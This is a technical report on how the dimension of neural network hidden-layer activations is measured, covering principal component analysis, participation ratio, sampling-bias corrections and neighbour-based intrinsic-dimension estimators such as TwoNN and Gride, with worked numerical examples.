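# Measuring low-dimensional structure in the hidden layers of neural networks, and where correlation and principal component analysis fail

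## Hidden activations as points in space, and three meanings of "low-dimensional"

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a sequence of layers, each made up of units. In the simplest design, each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. The result is a single number, the unit's activation. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. Anyone with a copy of the network can record every activation in them, but a hidden layer often has thousands of units, and reading their activations one at a time explains little.

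Researchers often treat a layer's activations as points in space. A layer with n units gives each input a list of n numbers, the activation vector, which locates one point in a space with n axes, one per unit. A thousand images give a cloud of a thousand points. Many studies report that such clouds fill only a small part of the space, and describe the layer as "low-dimensional". But researchers define dimension in different ways, and their figures for the same cloud can differ a hundredfold.

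### A layer of three units

Suppose that a layer has three units and that four inputs, A to D, produce these activations:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Input B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Input C | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Input D | 3 | 6 | 1 |

This is the activation matrix, with one row per input and one column per unit. The average activations are 2, 4 and 2. Subtracting them leaves deviations, and the mean squared deviation of a unit is its variance: 1, 4 and 1. The covariance of two units is the mean product of their deviations. It is 2 for units 1 and 2, which rise and fall together, and 0 for unit 3 with either of the others. The covariance matrix is the square table of these variances and covariances, here with rows (1, 2, 0), (2, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Dividing a covariance by the two units' standard deviations (the square roots of their variances) gives their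 correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1. For units 1 and 2 it is 2/(1 × 2) = 1. Unit 2's activation is always twice unit 1's, so it adds no information.

The axes of the space are the units, but the cloud has its own natural axes, the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. Multiplying an eigenvector by the matrix scales it without turning it. The scale factor is the eigenvalue, which equals the variance of the points along that direction. The eigenvalues here are 5 along (1, 2, 0), 1 along (0, 0, 1), and 0 along (2, −1, 0). They add up to 6, the same total as the three units' variances. The zero means that the four points lie in a plane. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these directions and ranks them by eigenvalue.

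The cloud needs exactly two directions. Real recordings contain noise, though, so hardly any eigenvalue is exactly zero, and researchers instead count the directions needed to reach a chosen share of the variance. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, give 80 per cent as a common threshold. The first direction above holds 5/6 of the variance, or 83 per cent, so one direction is enough by that rule. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, required 90 per cent, which would take two directions here. They also used correlations instead of covariances. For this cloud, correlations give eigenvalues of 2, 1 and 0, so even the 80 per cent rule requires two directions. Soft counts such as the participation ratio need no cutoff,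 but they still depend on how the variables are scaled.

### The manifold hypothesis

A flat plane is the simplest example of a manifold, a set that looks like flat space of some fixed dimension when viewed closely enough. Curves and the surface of a ball are also manifolds. The manifold hypothesis holds that high-dimensional data tend to lie near a manifold of much lower dimension. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) attributes this to physical constraints. For example, pictures of one solid object have as many coordinates as pixels, but they vary only with the camera's position and the light. *Manifold learning* (2023) formalizes the hypothesis by assuming that the data come from a probability distribution on or near a d-dimensional manifold in a space of D coordinates. For a hidden layer, D is the number of units.

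Without limits on the manifold's dimension, curvature and volume, the manifold hypothesis is almost impossible to refute, because some smooth curve passes through any finite set of points. *Manifold learning* describes one formal test of the hypothesis as impractical because the user must already know or estimate those quantities. Medina, Ness and colleagues (2018), in *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis*, think real data are more likely to lie near several manifolds than near one.

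Evidence from language models is mixed. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states in three model families have an intrinsic dimension of about 15 to 22, in spaces of 768 to 2,048 dimensions. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) applied a statistical test around individual tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads) and reports rejections of the manifold hypothesis in all four models it examined. Both results can be right, because the rejections concern the vectors that represent the vocabulary, while the 2026 paper measured hidden states. An estimator of dimension also returns a number whether or not the data lie on a manifold.

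Machine learning researchers have looked at hidden layers this way since at least the 1990s. Blank (1997), in *Learning to See Analogies*, trained a small network to find corresponding parts of letters in different typefaces, ran PCA on its hidden activations and found that the first component alone separated the two kinds of letter part. Neuroscientists began with brain recordings. Jazayeri and Ostojic point out that the primary motor cortex has millions of neurons and uses them to control the few muscles in a movement. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality*, recounts how, from the early 2000s, a handful of components repeatedly explained most of the activity in recordings of dozens to hundreds of neurons. Describing larger recordings in mice later seemed to require nearly every neuron. Perich sees no real conflict between these results, partly because an animal doing one simple laboratory task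 has little occasion to produce varied activity. Similarly, a network's cloud of activations depends on the chosen inputs as well as on the layer.

### Ambient, linear and intrinsic dimension

Perich also explains that "dimension" has several meanings. The ambient dimension is the number of units. The linear dimension is the number of straight directions needed to capture the data, or a stated share of their variance. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the set where the data lie, even if that set is curved. Perich illustrates this with a paper crane, a two-dimensional sheet that takes up three dimensions once folded. His neural example is the activity of grid cells, which track a rat's position. This activity has an ambient dimension above 100 and a linear dimension of about six, but an intrinsic dimension of two, because it lies on the surface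 of a torus.

Terminology varies between papers. "Embedding dimension" means the linear dimension in Jazayeri and Ostojic, the number of units in Ansuini and colleagues, and the number of coordinates that an algorithm outputs in *Manifold learning*. *Perturbing low dimensional activity manifolds in spiking neuronal networks* uses "intrinsic manifold" for a linear subspace. *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds* (De and Chaudhuri, 2023) uses "linear dimension", which is harder to misread.

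The gap between linear and intrinsic dimension has no upper limit, and a single curve is enough to show it. Let t run from 0 to 2π, and send each t to the point

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, ..., cos kt, sin kt).

The first pair of coordinates goes round a circle once, the second pair goes round its own circle twice, and the last pair goes round k times. The single number t fixes the whole point, so the curve's intrinsic dimension is 1. The curve never crosses itself, because t can be recovered from the first pair alone. If t is spread evenly, every coordinate has mean 0 and variance ½. Any two different coordinates have covariance 0, because the products of these sines and cosines average to zero over a full turn. All 2k eigenvalues of the covariance matrix therefore equal ½, so PCA has no low-variance direction to drop and the linear dimension is 2k. With k = 50, the linear dimension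 is 100 although the intrinsic dimension is still 1, and the 80 per cent rule reduces the count only to 80.

The curve does this by winding. All its points lie on a sphere of radius √k, about 7 when k = 50, but its length is about 1,300, some 29 times the distance round the sphere. A sparse sample misses the winding. For example, 101 evenly spaced values of t give points that are all exactly √101 from one another, so the distances show no sign of a curve. Intrinsic dimension describes the set at small scales, and the points in a finite sample may be too far apart to reveal it. Ansuini and colleagues therefore warn that the intrinsic dimension of real data always depends on the scale of the analysis.

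Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived a similar curve for the names of the months from the statistics of language. They assume that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them, and falls off exponentially as the interval grows. The word vectors then trace a loop whose coordinates are cosines and sines of rising frequency, as above, but the higher frequencies are weaker. The n-th pair has a squared amplitude proportional to 1/(1 + σ²π²n²), where σ sets how slowly co-occurrence falls off. By this formula, for large σ and many points round the loop, the first 12 directions hold 90 per cent of the variance and the first 24 hold 95 per cent, while the exact linear dimension grows with every point added. The predicted shapes agreed well with word vectors from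 a model trained on Wikipedia and with the internal vectors of a large language model. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, including one that yields a sphere for celestial objects.

De and Chaudhuri reached similar conclusions for neurons that each respond most strongly to one preferred value of a variable. If the variable is circular and each neuron's response is a bell curve whose width is a fraction σ of the circle, about 0.44/σ principal components hold 95 per cent of the variance. A width of 1 per cent gives about 44 components for a single angle. The number of components grows exponentially with the number of variables, and exceeds 600,000 for eight variables even when the bell curves are broad.

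Neural networks routinely bend flat data. ReLU, a common nonlinear function, replaces negative numbers with 0. The points (−1, 3), (1, 1) and (3, −1) lie on a straight line, but ReLU sends them to (0, 3), (1, 1) and (3, 0), which do not lie on a line. *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses a drawing of this kind to show how a layer can raise the linear dimension while the data still form a bent line. The same effect appears in VGG-16, a large image classifier whose last hidden layer has 4,096 units. Ansuini and colleagues needed about 200 principal components to hold 90 per cent of the variance in that layer, while TwoNN, which estimates intrinsic dimension from distances between near neighbours, gave about 18.

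A dimension count based on a share of the variance can be smaller than the intrinsic dimension, although an exact linear dimension cannot. Suppose points are spread evenly over a flat sheet 100 units long and 1 wide. Variance grows with the square of length, so the long direction holds 99.99 per cent of it, and PCA at any usual threshold gives one dimension for this two-dimensional sheet. The narrow direction may still matter. Ansuini and colleagues took images of handwritten digits and added a random brightness to each, the same for all its pixels, which greatly stretched the cloud of points along one line. The estimated intrinsic dimension of the images fell from about 13 to about 3, although the change had given them one more way to vary, so stretching misleads neighbour-based estimates too. A small network trained on the altered images still reached about 98 per cent accuracy, which required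 using the directions that the stretching had made look negligible.

### What "the network compresses" can mean

Papers often describe a network as compressing its inputs, which may mean that the activations occupy fewer straight directions, that they have fewer degrees of freedom, or that they carry less information about the input. None of these implies the others. Keeping only the first two coordinates of the many-frequency curve with k = 50 reduces the linear dimension from 100 to 2, but the intrinsic dimension stays at 1 and every t remains recoverable. Moving each point along the original curve by a random amount, anywhere up to a full turn, leaves both dimensions unchanged but removes all information about the original t. Flattening the thin sheet onto its long axis removes a degree of freedom, but the PCA count at 99 per cent is 1 before and after.

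Principal component analysis measures variation along straight directions, and estimators such as TwoNN estimate the number of degrees of freedom. This report covers those two senses of "low-dimensional". Measuring information, the third sense, requires other tools. Ansuini and colleagues mention it only to note that the fall in intrinsic dimension towards the output resembles a trend other researchers found in information about the input. That resemblance is weak evidence that the two trends are the same thing.

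### Why anyone measures it

One reason to measure low-dimensional structure is to find out what a network represents. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps count of the characters in a line of text. The average activation vectors for counts 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six principal components hold 95 per cent of their variance, so the intrinsic dimension is 1 and the linear dimension is about 6. A linear regression on the model's early activations predicted the count very well (R² = 0.985), but a researcher who had only that result might have wrongly concluded that the model stores the count along a straight line.

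Dimension can also be used to compare networks. Unit 12 in one network has no counterpart in another, so activations cannot be matched unit by unit, but dimension does not depend on how the units are numbered. Ansuini and colleagues could therefore plot 14 image classifiers of different widths and depths on one chart.

The most ambitious hope is to judge a network's quality without labelled test data, since computing intrinsic dimension requires no labels. Across those 14 classifiers, networks with a lower intrinsic dimension of the training images in the last hidden layer tended to have a lower error on new images, with a correlation of 0.94. However, the 14 networks come from only three families of design, and the correlation does not show whether low dimension makes a network accurate or merely accompanies accuracy.

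## Counting directions of variance with principal components

The three-unit layer's eigenvalues, 5, 1 and 0, are easy to read directly. A layer of 4,096 units has 4,096 eigenvalues, so researchers summarize them with a single number. That number depends heavily on which summary they choose, how they preprocess the activations and how many inputs they use.

### The procedure

PCA starts from an activation matrix with P rows (inputs) and N columns (units).

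1. Centre the data by subtracting each column's mean from that column. Call the result X.
2. Form the covariance matrix C = XᵀX/P. Some researchers divide by P − 1 instead, which rescales every eigenvalue equally and changes none of the counts below.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C, scale each to length 1 and sort them by eigenvalue, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_N.
4. Project each centred input onto the eigenvectors by taking dot products. The results are the input's scores.

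In the three-unit layer, input A has deviations (−1, −2, 1) from the average. The first eigenvector, scaled to length 1, is (1, 2, 0)/√5, so A's first score is −√5, or about −2.24. Its second score is 1. The four inputs have first scores of −2.24, −2.24, 2.24 and 2.24, with variance 5, and second scores of 1, −1, 1 and −1, with variance 1. These variances are the eigenvalues, and the two sets of scores are uncorrelated.

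Keeping only the first score turns A from (1, 2, 3) into (1, 2, 2), a squared error of 1. The other three inputs have the same error, so the mean squared error is also 1, which equals the discarded eigenvalue. In general, the mean squared error is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues.

Plotting the first two or three scores is the oldest use of PCA on hidden layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that Elman did this in 1991 to follow the state of a recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word. Counting the directions is a separate use, which requires a rule for deciding which ones to count.

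### Four summaries of the spectrum

Component k's share of the total variance, pₖ, is its eigenvalue λₖ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. If a layer of 100 units has one eigenvalue of 100 and ninety-nine of 1, the eigenvalues add up to 199, so p₁ is 100/199, or about 0.50.

| Summary | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent count | smallest k for which p₁ + … + pₖ ≥ 0.9 | 81 |
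| Effective rank | exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ) | 19.7 |
| Participation ratio | (Σ λₖ)² / Σ λₖ² | 3.9 |
| Decay exponent | the α for which λₖ is roughly proportional to k^(−α) | 0.2 or 0, depending on the fit |

The 90 per cent count depends only on where the running total of the spectrum crosses 90 per cent. The first component holds just over half the variance and each of the others holds half a per cent, so reaching 90 per cent takes 80 more. A cutoff of 50 per cent would give 1 component, 80 per cent would give 61, and 95 per cent would give 91. Statisticians have proposed many rules for choosing how many components to keep. *Component retention in principal component analysis with application to cDNA microarray data* divides them into heuristics and statistical methods, and reports Jolliffe's criticism that methods which assume a distribution often assume an unrealistic one and tend to keep too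 many components.

The participation ratio also equals 1/Σpₖ², and squaring gives large eigenvalues most of the influence. In the example, the first component contributes 0.2525 to Σpₖ² and the other ninety-nine together contribute 0.0025. If one component holds half the variance, the ratio cannot exceed 4, even in a layer of a million units. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work finding that if the ratio is D, the first D components typically explain 70 to 80 per cent of the variance. In the example, the first four explain only 52 per cent.

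The effective rank gives small eigenvalues more influence than the participation ratio does, because it weights each share by its logarithm instead of by the share itself. It is never smaller than the participation ratio. The two are equal only when all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal, in which case both equal the number of nonzero eigenvalues. Del Giudice (2020) likewise describes effective dimensionality as the equivalent number of orthogonal dimensions with equal variance.

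The term "effective rank" is used for calculations from either the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix or the singular values of a data matrix, and the two give different results. *The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) uses singular values, as does *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022), which proposes the same entropy formula as a label-free predictor of accuracy. The singular values of X are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues of C, so using them shrinks the example's 100-to-1 gap to 10-to-1 and raises the effective rank of the same cloud from 19.7 to about 88.

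The decay exponent α describes the shape of the spectrum rather than counting directions. Researchers can estimate it by plotting ln λₖ against ln k and fitting a straight line, whose slope is −α. In the example, fitting all 100 points gives an α of about 0.2 and leaving out the first point gives 0, but neither value is much use because the spectrum does not follow a power law. When a spectrum does follow one, α indicates how the participation ratio changes with the layer's width. With α = 2, the ratio never exceeds 2.5 at any width, while with α = 1 it is about 48 for 4,096 units and keeps growing as the layer widens. Garrido and colleagues compare RankMe with α-ReQ, which scores networks by this decay, and argue that α-ReQ's assumptions fail when a network's outputs collapse into only some of the available directions.

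### Centring and scaling

Leaving out the centring step, as RankMe's formula does, can greatly change the measured dimension. Suppose a cloud has variance 1 in each of 100 directions and its centre lies at distance 10 from the origin. Its participation ratio is 100. Without centring, the direction of the mean gains an extra 10² = 100, which gives one eigenvalue of 101 and ninety-nine of 1, and the ratio falls to 3.9. ReLU layers are prone to this error because their activations are never negative, so the cloud's centre usually lies well away from the origin.

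Chun and colleagues also distinguish two ways to centre the activations. Subtracting each unit's mean over the inputs, as in step 1, is suited to studying how a layer represents a set of inputs, while subtracting each input's mean over the units is suited to studying how the units vary together. The two methods generally give different dimensions.

Many researchers also divide each centred column by its standard deviation, so that every unit has variance 1. PCA then works on correlations instead of covariances. In the three-unit layer, this raises the participation ratio from 36/26 (about 1.4) to 9/5 (1.8). If a layer has 1,000 uncorrelated units, 999 with variance 1 and one with variance 10,000, scaling raises the ratio from 1.2 to 1,000. This matters for language models because some of them contain outlier units of this sort.

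Analysts in other fields scale their variables when these come in different units of measurement. *Assessing the Dynamics and Complexity of Disease Pathogenicity Using 4-Dimensional Immunological Data* gives the usual reason, that correlations weight all variables equally. This reason is weak for activations, which are all on one scale, but there is another reason to scale them in a ReLU network. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged but increases the unit's variance a hundredfold, so any count based on covariance can change. Counts based on correlation avoid this problem, but unlike covariance-based counts, they change when the axes of the activation space are rotated. They also give a unit that barely responds the same weight as one that responds strongly. Neither choice is right for every purpose,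 and a reported dimension means little unless the choice is reported with it.

Scaling has one further advantage, which is that it makes the participation ratio easy to understand. Huang (2018), in *Mechanisms of dimensionality reduction and decorrelation in deep neural networks*, related the ratio to the overall strength of covariance in a layer. (Huang calls it "intrinsic dimensionality", although it measures straight directions.) For units of variance 1, the relation becomes

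participation ratio = N / (1 + (N − 1)r²),

where r² is the average squared correlation between different units. The ratio is N when no units correlate. It drops quickly when they do: if every pair among 4,096 units has a correlation of just 0.1, the ratio is about 98.

### Why small samples give low counts

Correlations also arise by chance. If two units are truly uncorrelated, their correlation in a sample of P inputs will still not be exactly zero, and its square averages about 1/P. Putting r² = 1/P into the formula gives a participation ratio of about

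NP / (N + P).

Suppose that all 4,096 units in a layer are independent and have equal variance, so that the true ratio is 4,096. A researcher who uses 1,000 inputs will get an estimate of about 804. The whole shortfall comes from chance correlations between units, which are typically about 0.03 in size. With 10,000 inputs, the estimate is still about 2,900. Getting within 10 per cent of the true ratio requires nine inputs for every unit, or nearly 37,000.

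Having fewer points than dimensions also distorts the other counts. A thousand points, once centred, span at most 999 dimensions, so at least 3,097 of the 4,096 sample eigenvalues are exactly zero, and no rule applied to this spectrum can return a count above 999. Although every true eigenvalue is 1, the Marchenko–Pastur law, a result about random covariance matrices, predicts that the nonzero sample eigenvalues lie between about 1.05 and 9.1.

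Chun and colleagues derived a more general law. If γ is the true participation ratio, and an experimenter records Q units from a much larger population in response to P inputs, then on average

1/(measured ratio) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ.

The Q term matters for brain recordings, which capture only a few neurons. Researchers can record the whole layer of an artificial network, so the term drops out. Setting γ = N then recovers NP/(N + P). The law assumes that P, Q and γ are large and that activation vectors have similar lengths. If a tenth of the inputs produce nearly all of the large vectors, 1,000 inputs count as only about 100.

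This gives a quick check on published figures. A measured ratio of 50 from 2,000 inputs implies a true ratio of about 51, so the correction is small, but a measured ratio of 800 from 1,000 inputs implies a true ratio of about 4,000. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) used 2,000 inputs per layer and no correction. For 11 image classifiers trained from scratch, the final-layer ratios ranged from 1.9 to 4.2, so the bias there is probably negligible, although the same procedure would halve a true ratio of 2,000.

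### The corrected estimator

The source of the bias is easier to see if the participation ratio is written without eigenvalues. For centred activation vectors x and y from two independently chosen inputs, it equals

(average of |x|²)² / (average of (x·y)²).

The ordinary calculation estimates the denominator by averaging over all pairs of sampled inputs, including each input paired with itself. In the example with 4,096 independent units of variance 1, (x·y)² averages 4,096 when the inputs differ and about 4,096², or 16.8 million, when they are the same. With 1,000 inputs, self-pairs are one in a thousand of the pairs but make up 80 per cent of the denominator.

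Chun and colleagues therefore average only over different inputs. The true mean activation is unknown, and subtracting the sample mean would tie the inputs together again, so they work with the raw activations and use extra terms to remove the mean. When all the units are available, the estimator is A/B, with

A = ⟨|xᵢ|²|xⱼ|²⟩ − 2⟨|xᵢ|²(xⱼ·xₗ)⟩ + ⟨(xᵢ·xⱼ)(xₗ·xᵣ)⟩

B = ⟨(xᵢ·xⱼ)²⟩ − 2⟨(xᵢ·xⱼ)(xⱼ·xₗ)⟩ + ⟨(xᵢ·xⱼ)(xₗ·xᵣ)⟩.

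The angle brackets mean an average over all choices of four different inputs i, j, l and r, so the method needs at least four inputs. A is an unbiased estimate of the square of the sum of the eigenvalues, and B is an unbiased estimate of the sum of their squares. Their ratio is still somewhat biased, because dividing one unbiased estimate by another does not give an unbiased result, but this bias is usually much smaller than the one it replaces. A fuller version for brain recordings also leaves out products that pair a unit with itself. The amount of computation grows with the size of the data in the same way as for the ordinary ratio.

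Chun and colleagues first tested the fuller version on artificial data with a known dimensionality. They generated activations by randomly mixing 50 independent Gaussian variables and adding a little noise. With 200 inputs and 100 units, their general law predicts an ordinary ratio of about 29. The corrected estimator stayed close to 50 over wide ranges of input and unit counts, with a small error when either count was very low.

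They then tested the estimators on four sets of brain recordings from mice, macaques and humans looking at natural images. Nobody knows the true dimension of these recordings, so they checked how much each estimate changed as they discarded inputs or neurons. The corrected estimator's estimates changed least. This is weaker evidence than the results on artificial data, because a stable estimate can still be wrong.

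The last global test used Llama 3, a language model with 4,096 units per layer, and 483 sentences in each of nine languages. Chun and colleagues recorded the activations at the final token of each sentence. All of the improvement came from correcting for the sampling of inputs. Correcting only for the sampling of units did no better than the ordinary ratio, as expected when every unit is available. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary ratio was far too low in each layer, but it rose and fell across layers in roughly the right pattern. This gives some support to papers that compare layers using one fixed sample, but small samples shrink the differences between large ratios. With 48 inputs, the general law predicts measured ratios of about 32 and 46 for true ratios of 100 and 1,000.

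Noise, by contrast, raises the count. If ten directions out of 1,000 have variance 1 and the rest have none, the participation ratio is 10. Adding noise with a variance of 0.01 in every direction raises it to about 39. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes this problem for vectors that represent a language model's tokens, each computed by averaging over the contexts in which the token appears. Averaging over too few contexts leaves noise in the vectors. A better model's vectors also vary more with context, so the error differs between the models being compared. The paper splits the contexts into two halves and computes covariances between them, because independent noise in the two halves cancels on average. Chun and colleagues use the same idea for repeated brain recordings.

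### Which claims need which assumptions

Even an exact spectrum, free of sampling error, supports some conclusions and not others.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The first k components give the best k-dimensional linear compression of the recorded activations, in squared error | Nothing about the shape of the cloud |
| They compress new activations nearly as well | A large sample of similar inputs |
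| The scores on different components are uncorrelated | Nothing about the shape of the cloud |
| The scores are independent, and the mean and covariance describe the cloud fully | A Gaussian distribution |
| The components are the network's own variables | Variables that lie along orthogonal directions, do not correlate and have unequal variances, plus evidence that the network uses them |

The compression claim follows from Pythagoras' theorem. For any k-dimensional flat surface through the cloud's centre, each point's squared distance from the centre splits into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular part is the compression error. The total is the same for every surface, so the surface with the least error keeps the most variance, and the first k eigenvectors span it. However, squared error in the activations doesn't measure error in the network's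 output. For example, the classifier for digits of random brightness needed directions that held a tiny share of the variance.

The mean and covariance fully describe a Gaussian cloud, but other clouds with the same mean and covariance can have very different shapes. For example, the winding curve with 50 frequencies has the same spectrum as a round Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions. Uncorrelated variables can also be dependent. If points are spread evenly around a circle centered at the origin, their two coordinates are uncorrelated, but knowing one determines the other up to its sign.

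The hardest claim to support about principal components is that each one matches a feature the layer stores. This is also the claim that interests people who want to know how a network works. If a layer stores two independent features, each with variance 1, along directions 60 degrees apart, the eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, and the eigenvectors point along the sum and the difference of the two directions. Each component mixes both features equally, so PCA finds neither. PCA also mixes the features if their directions are at right angles but the features correlate. If the features are orthogonal, uncorrelated and equal in variance, PCA returns an arbitrary pair of perpendicular axes in their plane. And if the layer is in superposition, storing more features than it has units, PCA cannot list them all, because it never returns more directions than there are units.

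Barez and colleagues make similar criticisms of PCA as a way to extract features. They add that much of the interesting information is present only in certain contexts, and overall variance does not capture this. They cite benchmarks on detecting concepts in a language model's activations and on steering the model by altering those activations. PCA did worse on these benchmarks than most of the alternatives, including sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that learn to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a long list. PCA has beaten sparse autoencoders at some tasks that involve locating a variable inside a network, but it still generally does worse than simple methods that learn from labelled examples.

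## Estimating curved dimension from distances between neighbours

PCA fits straight directions to the whole cloud, so it gives 100 dimensions for the winding curve with 50 frequencies. But any manifold is nearly flat at close range. If points fill a flat d-dimensional region evenly, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies the number of points inside it by 2^d, which is 2 on a line, 4 on a sheet and about 1,000 in ten dimensions. Many estimators of intrinsic dimension calculate d from this rate of growth. They use only the distances between points, so rotating the activation space does not change the result.

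### TwoNN

TwoNN, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Suppose that the density of points is constant out to r₂. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to lie anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds m when the nearest neighbour lies within r₂/m of the centre. That smaller ball takes up a fraction (1/m)^d of the larger ball's volume, so

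P(r₂/r₁ > m) = m^(−d).

The formula does not depend on density, so crowded and sparse regions produce the same distribution of ratios, provided the density changes little within each neighbourhood. A quarter of the ratios exceed 2 on a flat sheet, compared with about one in a thousand in ten dimensions.

Differentiating gives the probability density of a ratio, d·m^(−d−1). If the N ratios are independent, their log-likelihood is N ln d − (d + 1) Σ ln mᵢ, which peaks where N/d = Σ ln mᵢ. The maximum-likelihood estimate is therefore

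d = N / Σ ln mᵢ.

If five points have ratios of 1.05, 1.10, 1.20, 1.35 and 1.60, the logarithms are 0.049, 0.095, 0.182, 0.300 and 0.470. Their sum is 1.097, so d is 5/1.097, or about 4.6. This estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 9.3, because it uses only five points. The relative error shrinks as 1/√N, to about 2 per cent for 2,000 independent ratios.

Facco and colleagues instead estimated the dimension d by fitting a line. If F(m) is the share of ratios no larger than m, then −ln(1 − F(m)) = d ln m, so plotting the left side against ln m should give a straight line through the origin with slope d. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) reports that Facco and colleagues recommended leaving out the largest ratios, which are the noisiest. A clear bend in the plot means that the assumptions have failed, so the plot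 is useful even to someone who prefers the formula.

### Using more neighbours

Levina and Bickel's maximum-likelihood estimator (2004), usually shortened to MLE, uses the k nearest neighbours of each point. Given the distance r_k to the k-th neighbour, each nearer one is equally likely to lie anywhere in the ball, so ln(r_k/r_j) averages 1/d. The estimate at one point is

d = (k − 1) / [ln(r_k/r₁) + … + ln(r_k/r_(k−1))].

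With k = 2, only one logarithm remains, and the estimator becomes TwoNN. For large samples and large k, replacing k − 1 by k − 2 in the numerator removes the bias and leaves a variance of d²/(k − 3). If d is 10 and k is 20, estimates at single points still have a standard deviation of about 2.4.

Researchers therefore combine the estimates from all the points, and the result depends on which average they use. The five ratios above give single-point estimates of 20.5, 10.5, 5.5, 3.3 and 2.1. Their ordinary mean is 8.4, nearly twice the maximum-likelihood answer of 4.6. Levina and Bickel used the ordinary mean, but MacKay and Ghahramani pointed out that maximizing the likelihood leads to the harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average reciprocal), which gives 4.6.

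A third estimator, Gride, compares the distance to the k-th neighbour with the distance to the 2k-th. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, derives it from the same assumption of locally constant density. If the ratio of the two distances is μ, the inner ball takes up a fraction μ^(−d) of the outer ball's volume. The outer ball has 2k − 1 points inside it, and the edge of the inner ball passes through the middle one, so this fraction is usually near a half. A typical ratio is therefore 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 on a sheet and 1.07 in ten dimensions. The full probability density is

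p(μ) = d (μ^d − 1)^(k−1) / [B(k, k) μ^((2k−1)d+1)],

where B is the beta function. Setting k = 1 recovers TwoNN. For larger k no simple formula gives the best d, but the likelihood has a single peak, and a computer finds it quickly.

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, point out that TwoNN, the MLE and Gride are all meant to estimate the same quantity, the pointwise dimension. This is the power d for which the share of the data within distance r of a point shrinks like r^d as r approaches zero. A finite sample has no neighbours at distance zero, so each estimate describes the data at some r greater than zero.

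### How the estimate depends on scale

Doimo placed 20,000 points along a flat spiral and added random noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate. TwoNN correctly gave a dimension of 2 where neighbours were closer together than σ, because the noise scatters points across the plane at that scale. It gave 1 once neighbours were more than about 10σ apart, which is also correct for that scale.

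Researchers can move to larger scales in two ways. Facco and colleagues discard points at random, keeping half, then a quarter and so on, which leaves the remaining neighbours further apart. Gride keeps all the points and uses more distant neighbours. On the flat spiral, results from the halving method still favoured two dimensions when neighbours were about 4σ apart, while those from Gride already favoured one at about 3σ. On a noisy spiral in three dimensions, Gride gave an estimate of 1.006 at a scale where TwoNN still gave 1.3 and the MLE gave 1.48.

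To choose a scale, researchers look for a plateau, a range over which the estimate hardly changes. Doimo found one in a set of 7,797 recordings of spoken letters, where the Gride estimate stayed near 17 while the scale parameter changed fourfold. There was no clear plateau for images of the handwritten digit 1, where the estimates rose from 8 to 13 as the neighbourhoods shrank. Estimates for hidden layers can also vary with scale. Doimo measured the activations of ResNet152, an image classifier, for 90,000 images and found that the estimates fell as the neighbourhoods grew, most sharply in the layers with the highest estimates. A dimension reported for such layers is incomplete without the scale at which it was estimated.

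Scale also explains why random brightness lowered the estimated dimension of the handwritten digits. The changes in brightness spread the images so far apart along one line that their extent in other directions became small compared with the gaps between neighbours.

Larger neighbourhoods give narrower error bars, but these can be badly misleading. For points spread evenly over a two-dimensional region, Gride with k = 256 gave 1.930 ± 0.001, an error 70 times the stated margin. Doimo attributes this error to the edges of the region, where points lack neighbours on one side. The error-bar calculation also assumes that the ratios are independent, although neighbourhoods of 512 points overlap heavily.

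### Spanning trees and persistent homology

Another family of estimators measures how a network of links grows as the sample does. A minimum spanning tree joins all the points, without loops, using the smallest possible total length of straight links. If n points fill a d-dimensional region of fixed size, the gaps between neighbours shrink in proportion to n^(−1/d). The tree has n − 1 links of roughly that length, so its total length grows as

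n × n^(−1/d) = n^((d−1)/d).

To estimate d, researchers build trees on subsamples of increasing size and plot the logarithm of tree length against ln n. The slope s of the best-fitting line is (d − 1)/d, so d = 1/(1 − s). The slope approaches 0 on a curve, because new points divide up the same path, and is ½ on a sheet. If a sample four times as large makes the tree 3.48 times as long, the slope is 0.9 and d is 10.

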